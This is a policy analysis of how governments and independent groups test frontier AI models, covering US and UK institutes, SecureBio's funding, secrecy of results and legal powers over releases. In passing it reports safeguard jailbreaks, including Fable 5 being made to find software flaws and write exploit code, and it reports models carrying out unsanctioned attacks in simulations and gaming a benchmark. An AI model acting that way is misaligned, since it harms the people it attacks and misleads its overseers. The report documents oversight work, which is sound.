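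Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said the appointment had been interim from the start. That makes his departure less alarming than Burns's, but it also means the center had been without a director who was expected to stay since April. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

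Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained next, in a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why the center had taken down information about its testing agreements, and why it could no longer publish assessments. He wanted answers by 1 September. His description of Fall as ousted comes from press reports and conflicts with the official's version.

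Khanna's main concern was Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to test them for censorship and party propaganda and publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna wrote that it had stopped doing so. Budd also wrote about Chinese models, praising the center's published work on them, particularly its research on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Neither letter mentions biology, so pandemic risk was not the reason for the political pressure to resume publication.

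ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes a September order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. By October the center had been renamed CAISSI, probably because of that order. The duties NIST lists for the center are much the same as before.

On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Four weeks later, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quoted two former officials as saying that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and may describe the same change. The White House didn't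 answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise the center's work, or that someone could alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the center more attention, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the center's biggest weakness had been that nobody was obliged to listen to it. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the assessments stay unpublished.

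The center also has little funding. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. The two comparisons are roughly consistent, since both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

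A laboratory trial with 640 people would cost roughly $8 million, four-fifths of the center's $10 million yearly allocation. The center could hardly pay for one without outside help or a much larger budget.

Congress funds the center, so a developer that dislikes a result can't withdraw the money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may sincerely want a competent government tester, but if the center's growth comes to depend on lobbying by the companies it tests, its staff will have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

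### What the halt left out

The Associated Press slightly overstates the change when it writes that the center has stopped publishing its research. In July, after the reported order, NIST and UK AISI each published their joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. In October the center and two security agencies issued guidance on testing AI agents safely. Scale AI also published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from its partnership with the center.

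DualChem and the guidance are fairly easy to reconcile with the order. Scale owns the benchmark and published the results itself, so the results aren't the center's assessment of any model. The guidance covers testing practice and doesn't assess any model.

The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to explain, because the center was supposed to have stopped publishing such documents. Officials may have exempted it because the model was Chinese, because UK AISI was a partner and would have published anyway, or because the subject was cyber. Khanna's letter suggests that the halt was also partial in another way. He complains that the center's "latest evaluations" of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which implies that other parts still came out.

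A partial halt can mislead the public more than a complete one. According to AISI's summary, the main finding on Kimi K3 was that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The two institutes also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Both findings may well be right, but readers will still get a lopsided picture if a government publishes unflattering results about a foreign rival and withholds its results on American models. This joint assessment is what such a policy would produce, but one assessment isn't enough to show that the administration has such a policy.

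### UK AISI's freedom to embarrass

British testers are also close to political power. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, which Transformer counts as a strength. People were alarmed, however, by the news that American staff might report to the White House. The different reactions are at least partly justified, because UK AISI hasn't had a director removed over a former employer and still publishes results that are awkward for companies and for itself.

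On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute took some risk by naming OpenAI, which gives it access to models and safeguards voluntarily. It also published a long account of its own accident in July, although a cautious ministry might have preferred a short one.

The record is less convincing in biology, where UK AISI rarely names models. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because of its own security rules, the developers' confidentiality or a minister's preference. Security rules are the most plausible explanation, because the tasks are so sensitive. But the institute's openness about cyber results doesn't show that it would be equally free to publish a bad biology result about a named model.

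Funding is less of a worry. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government gave the institute a further £120 million in October, and calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. (The article prints the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion matches pounds.) Reid also writes that Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI. That gives ministers a reason to protect the institute's reputation, because the role depends on results that others trust. But ministers also want American AI companies to invest in Britain, and a single unfavourable report could bring the two aims into conflict.

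### SecureBio's funders and AEF-1

SecureBio doesn't answer to a minister, but it has to find its own money. Much of it has come from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes one grant and links to three more:

- $4 million over three years for general support
- $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a genetic sequencing programme connected with pandemics
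- $37,000 for a study of how groups of experts do on the Virology Capabilities Test
- $18,550 for the public dashboard of model scores

Only $55,550 of this roughly $7.5 million was specifically for AI testing, although SecureBio can also spend general support on it. The $4 million is about $1.3 million a year and doesn't depend on any developer's goodwill. Income like this makes it easier for a small group to risk annoying a company.

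Open Philanthropy files these benchmark grants under potential risks from advanced AI, and a foundation that gives money to reduce a danger may be more receptive to evidence that the danger is large. The $37,000 study is weak evidence against such a bias, because it compares models with teams of experts, who will probably do better than the lone virologists in the original baseline. A funder that wanted only frightening results would have had little reason to pay for a tougher human comparison.

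Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as the publication discloses, and Transformer has argued for a stronger US center. Because of this shared funder, SecureBio's scores and Transformer's reporting are not entirely independent evidence when both support more testing. The overlap doesn't make the scores wrong, and readers can check most of the facts about the center's budget and leadership in other sources.

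SecureBio also earns money from the organisations it informs. It licenses some of its tests to developers and has government contracts in the United States and Europe. It is unclear how much developers pay for the licences, or whether OpenAI paid for the assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. The amounts matter because a developer that provides 40% of a tester's income can put pressure on it without threatening to leave, whereas losing one that provides 2% would do little damage. SecureBio could make this clear by publishing each developer's share of its income beside its results.

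SecureBio's control over the work itself looks better. It chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra and published its finding of a gap in the model's trained refusals, which a company with a veto over the text would probably have cut.

SecureBio also aims to follow its own published principles, the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines, and AEF-1, the forum's standard for transparent independent assessments. Its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1. SecureBio does this review itself, so it is closer to a signed declaration than to an audit. An evaluator judging its own independence has some of the same incentive to be generous as a developer judging its own model. The declaration is still useful because it commits SecureBio to specific claims. If SecureBio states that it had enough access, readers can compare this with the dates and model variants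 it lists. Two evaluators could improve on this with little extra work by reviewing each other's reports.

No standard can make a developer invite an evaluator back. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government testing has if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can keep testing after developers stop inviting a private group, if they still give the government access.

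Developers also indirectly fund research that looks independent. *Latest from the FMF* describes a large wet-lab study of whether AI helps non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, is funding it with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. The description closely matches Active Site's trial, which found mainly that models gave novices no clear advantage. That result was convenient for the industry, but Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance and also published the weaker signs of a benefit. These precautions protect against a funder's influence better than a general promise of independence does, and the next trial should keep them regardless of who funds it.

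### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is trying a different arrangement, in which the government and the developers both contribute. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, announced the Lab on 24 October 2026. The Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds that a further £65 million will go to biological surveillance and to medical countermeasures for priority pathogens.

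The companies are contributing products and services rather than cash. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Together, these offers make up two-thirds of the headline £300 million. The Lab can spend model credits only on the donor's own models, and the credits presumably cost the donor less than their face value. These contributions may be just what the Lab needs for its research, but it can't use them to pay staff such as virologists.

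Google DeepMind's scientists and biosecurity specialists will work with the Lab on research. The company "will look to" provide access to its Gemini and specialised science models, a softer promise than the other two. Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to the life sciences, will provide biological models and expertise.

The Lab's first jobs are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, so it isn't mainly a testing body, despite its name. It will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for medicines designed with AI. Its wider mission covers biological risks that AI makes worse, so tests of general-purpose models would fit, but the government doesn't list them among the Lab's tasks. Hindustan Times reported that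 the Lab would help stop AI from assisting with biological weapons, which is consistent with this but may lead readers to expect an evaluator.

The government plans to make the Lab an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It also hopes for philanthropic money, which would make the Lab less dependent on ministers and developers. The announcement doesn't name a director or any committee members, or state who will appoint them. The government was still setting up the Lab at the time, and the announcement reports no model tests.

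The credits donated by OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly harmless when used for vaccine research, but they would be more of a problem if the Lab began to test those companies' models. It would then depend on the companies for computing, access and technical help, a closer dependence than SecureBio or UK AISI is known to have. The safest course would be to leave tests of their models to UK AISI, or at least to fix the credits in advance for several years so that a company couldn't reduce them after a bad result.

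People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, leads the company's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Reid doesn't suggest that he influenced the deal. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, which is a good reason to publish the terms of the agreements as well as the totals.

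### Whether the results should be secret

The administration hasn't publicly explained the American halt in any detail. Khanna cites a Wall Street Journal article whose headline links the halt to growing national security concerns. Those concerns have some basis, because a biology result can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. For example, if a tester reports that one model answers questions that all the others refuse, an attacker learns which model to try.

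A detailed assessment of an unreleased model can also show rival states how far an American company has got and what the government can measure. Budd concedes some of this in his letter when he warns of foreign adversaries who steal technology, poison training data or plant malicious instructions. The June executive order, which set up classified testing of cyber capability, is based on similar worries. Secrecy may also help testers gain access, because a developer will probably hand over a dangerous variant more readily if it trusts them to keep the results confidential.

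When results are unpublished, nobody else can check or compare them. Other scientists can do almost nothing with UK AISI's unpublished laboratory studies of novices, for example. Budd similarly argues that other researchers can build on the center's published findings and that businesses can use them to avoid insecure models.

Even a published score may not be enough to judge an agent's work. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent's final answer can look right even if the agent made a huge mistake on the way. Muthupandiyan and colleagues caught GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcut in ReproBAIT because they examined the model's work as well as its score. If a government releases only a summary, or nothing, the public has to trust that someone examined the work.

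Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which federal researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national safety standards. The comparison is useful but limited, because publishing a poor refusal rate might help someone choose a model to misuse, a risk that crash ratings don't carry.

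Testers can publish some of their material and withhold the rest. The Frontier Model Forum describes a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats whose release was on hold for an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would be dangerous. SecureBio waited until OpenAI had repaired the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra and released the model, then published the refusal rates and kept the tasks private. An attacker who reads that report learns about a weakness that no longer exists in the form SecureBio tested. A government could publish results in much the same way, including the model's name, the dates, the variants tested and the number of attempts.

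A ban on model assessments withholds much more than that, and it is hard to justify on safety grounds alone when NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment after the order. Anyone can download that model, and the two governments reported publicly that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An attacker could find that more useful than a biology score for a closed model whose developer had already fixed the problem.

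The case for secrecy is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. If a government found that such a model gave unusually good help with a dangerous biological task, it would have reason to warn DNA suppliers and health agencies privately before telling the public. But the weights would remain public meanwhile, and a determined attacker could run the same kind of test. A delay would give defenders some time to prepare, but after that, secrecy would mainly keep the finding from scientists and companies deciding whether to use the model.

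## Whether outside findings change what is released

An unpublished finding can still protect people if the developer acts on it. A developer may repair a fault voluntarily, because it promised in an agreement or safety framework to respond to such findings, or because the law lets an authority order a change. Nearly all the documented repairs were voluntary. The clearest case of a government forcing a change came in June 2026 and concerned hacking rather than biology.

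### Repairs by choice

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest account a developer has given of repairs to its biological safeguards. UK AISI began attacking these safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they tested it again. The two teams met about once a week.

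UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. OpenAI says UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one.

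The US center's best-documented finding that summer was a pair of product security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. The center at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the fix came after launch because the center was by then testing the released product.

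Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect its models. Both institutes tested several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these individually. It restructured the safeguards in response to one discovery, because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

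Outsiders can rarely confirm such repairs. NIST credits the US center's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the two companies' posts for details. AISI does the same in a short post with no before-and-after figures. The companies probably didn't invent the repairs, since both institutes could have contradicted them. But a reader can't tell how large the improvements were or how many reported weaknesses the companies chose not to fix.

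The repair to GPT-6.2 Astra is the exception in biology, because SecureBio measured the fault, tested the new version and published both results.

### Promises to respond

The US center's agreements, as NIST describes them, require little of developers after a bad result. When the center signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST said it planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". In announcing the May 2026 agreements, NIST similarly wrote of "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no duty to fix a fault or postpone a launch.

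The developers' own frameworks set firmer requirements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model it has classified as High, and also during development if it has classified the model as Critical. But OpenAI makes the classification itself, so an outside result, such as Sequitur Research's, creates an obligation only if the company accepts it as evidence that the model has crossed a threshold.

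The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains a more explicit promise to repair faults. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

- controls during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
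- outside auditors who assess the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord therefore names biology explicitly, but each company owes the duty to act to its own board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which leaves much for the signatories to define.

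An audit is also narrower than a capability test. An auditor can confirm that a company's biological filter works as designed without learning what the model would do if someone got past the filter. The company also hires the auditor, so the questions about SecureBio's income apply to auditors too.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (3 December 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't change what happens if it ignores its auditor.

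Existing law might make the promises partly enforceable. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised controls it didn't have could conceivably face such a case. But the case would punish only the false claim about safety, and a company could avoid it by promising less.

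### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

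The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property.

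The order sets a maximum of thirty days, which would be generous by the standards of this field, but no minimum. It does not require a developer to fix what the government finds or to wait until it is fixed. It explicitly rules out interpreting the section as authorising a mandatory licence or permit.

The order doesn't mention biology. A model becomes "covered" through its cyber capabilities alone, so a model with average hacking skill that could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work would fall outside the framework. A covered model could also have weak biological safeguards, and the order doesn't require the government to check for them. The US center can test biology under its separate agreements, but the order gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role and names no health agency as a participant.

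This omission probably reflects timing. Models' hacking abilities were improving fast, and officials in Washington were paying attention to them. Most of the order is about defending computer networks. The omission is hard to justify by the relative size of the risks, since the administration's own accord treats biology as a critical area.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but argues that it builds "significant institutional architecture". The law firm also describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing, which overlooks the US center's 40-odd evaluations. The firm is right that the architecture matters, because a later Congress could make it compulsory without having to build it from scratch.

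The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller developers were unhappy about that, which is understandable because it would be hard for them to prepare for a test without knowing the rules.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the concentration of authority in the NSA, which helps to set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time but would make a negative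 verdict harder to dismiss as political.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to a simpler weakness: a major developer could decline to take part. It notes that at least one bill in Congress would require testing before release for certain models.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order that ruled out licensing under its own terms. On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved partners. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access to both models for everyone.

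An outside finding led to the government's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

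So an outside finding can quickly change what is released, though it is disputed whether this one should have. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more serious account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model.

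The US center tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would support Anthropic's version, but the public had only the company's account of the finding. The center, whose independent result might have settled the argument, had been told to stop publishing its assessments that month.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export control powers for such a purpose, and adds that Anthropic said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is self-interested but probably true if the standard is that any jailbreak justifies a suspension, since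 UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

In a letter of 3 August that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released, five senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked about changes that officials request informally while a company faces a possible export control. A change made under that pressure would look voluntary in a system card.

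The limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, may be an example. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked for the limit. OpenAI may have limited the launch because it agreed with them, or because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. No public account ties the request to a particular test result.

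Anthropic has since promised to give the US government earlier access to both its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and let them test the replacements. It has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of a jailbreak, based on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could find the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

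The scale was written for cyber, but its first criterion would suit biology well. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat textbook material matters much less than one that gets it to correct a failed experiment. Applying the criterion would require capability scores for the model without safeguards, for weaker models and for ordinary tools, which biosecurity groups already collect.

### Powers in Europe, Illinois and Britain

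The EU has the most direct legal power over testing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents aren't enough to check compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

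Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American order, these powers aren't limited to cyber, and the AI Office has already arranged biology tests through the contract that involves SecureBio.

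The Commission's powers have limits. The Act doesn't require its approval before a launch, so an evaluation might not begin until people are already using the model. The rules also apply only to models on the European market, so a model offered only to selected American organisations, as Claude Mythos 5.1 was at first, might never be covered. The powers are also too new to have much of a record.

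Illinois has chosen audits, which its law, SB 315, introduces from 2028, at least a year after the accord's signatories are due to have hired their own auditors. An audit can show whether a company follows its safety procedures, which is useful when the company's framework is the only thing that obliges it to act. It is a weaker check on whether the procedures are any good, because a developer can fully comply with a poor test plan.

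Britain has the better-funded institute but no frontier AI law. When Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1, the government could express concern but had no power to require access. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the UK "will continue to test the most advanced models". Without a law, that testing depends on companies in another country and, if the reports about the White House are right, on that country's government.

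### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can cite how much the developers shared in 2025. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, variants with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off account bans so that testing could continue. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, showed testers its classifiers' scores, and communicated with them daily at critical times.

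All of this would be difficult to write into a statute. A company under a legal duty might supply only what the law required, have its lawyers review every answer, and stop volunteering the doubts that help a tester find a fault. Faults that take a day to fix when two engineers talk could take weeks to fix through formal notices.

The objection is that developers can refuse testers access, so testers can't guarantee that dangerous models will be tested. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a later test may still find a problem, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to American organisations, so the restriction alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

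UK AISI had reported Mythos 5's unsanctioned attacks only weeks earlier. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House's reported request is a more obvious explanation. But because access is voluntary, people could still suspect retaliation.

The events of June are some evidence against the fear that compelling developers ends their cooperation. Anthropic offered the US government more access after the suspension, along with staff and computing power. It was already working closely with officials, so the suspension may not have prompted the offer. Both leading developers also say they want rules. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for federal testing led by a stronger US center. OpenAI would like a single national regime, which would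 also be easier for it to comply with than a different law in every state.

A legal minimum seems the better option. A law could guarantee a tester access to a version of the model without guardrails and to the launch candidate for a fixed period, and require the developer to respond in writing to serious findings. Sharing prototypes and holding weekly meetings would remain voluntary. Developers would still have a reason to share more than the minimum, since they benefit from finding a fault before an attacker does. The Fable 5 episode suggests that such a law also needs a published standard and a way for the company to answer the evidence.

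More repairs like those of 2025 wouldn't settle the dispute, because they required fairly little of the developers. A company can fix most faults before launch and still ignore one that would delay the release by a month. Useful evidence would be a case in which an outside tester reported a serious fault, the developer postponed or restricted a release it had been ready to make, and the tester confirmed the repair. None of the titles or summaries on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 describes such a case. SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra show a repair before launch, but not whether OpenAI delayed the launch for it.

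Testers could collect this evidence without publishing anything dangerous by listing when they reported each serious fault, when the developer responded, whether the release plan changed and whether a retest succeeded. Europe may show whether a legal power to demand access makes developers share less voluntarily. The case for leaving testing voluntary will be much weaker if developers keep sharing prototypes with UK AISI while the Commission can demand access, but its supporters' worry will prove justified if developers start giving every tester only what European law requires.
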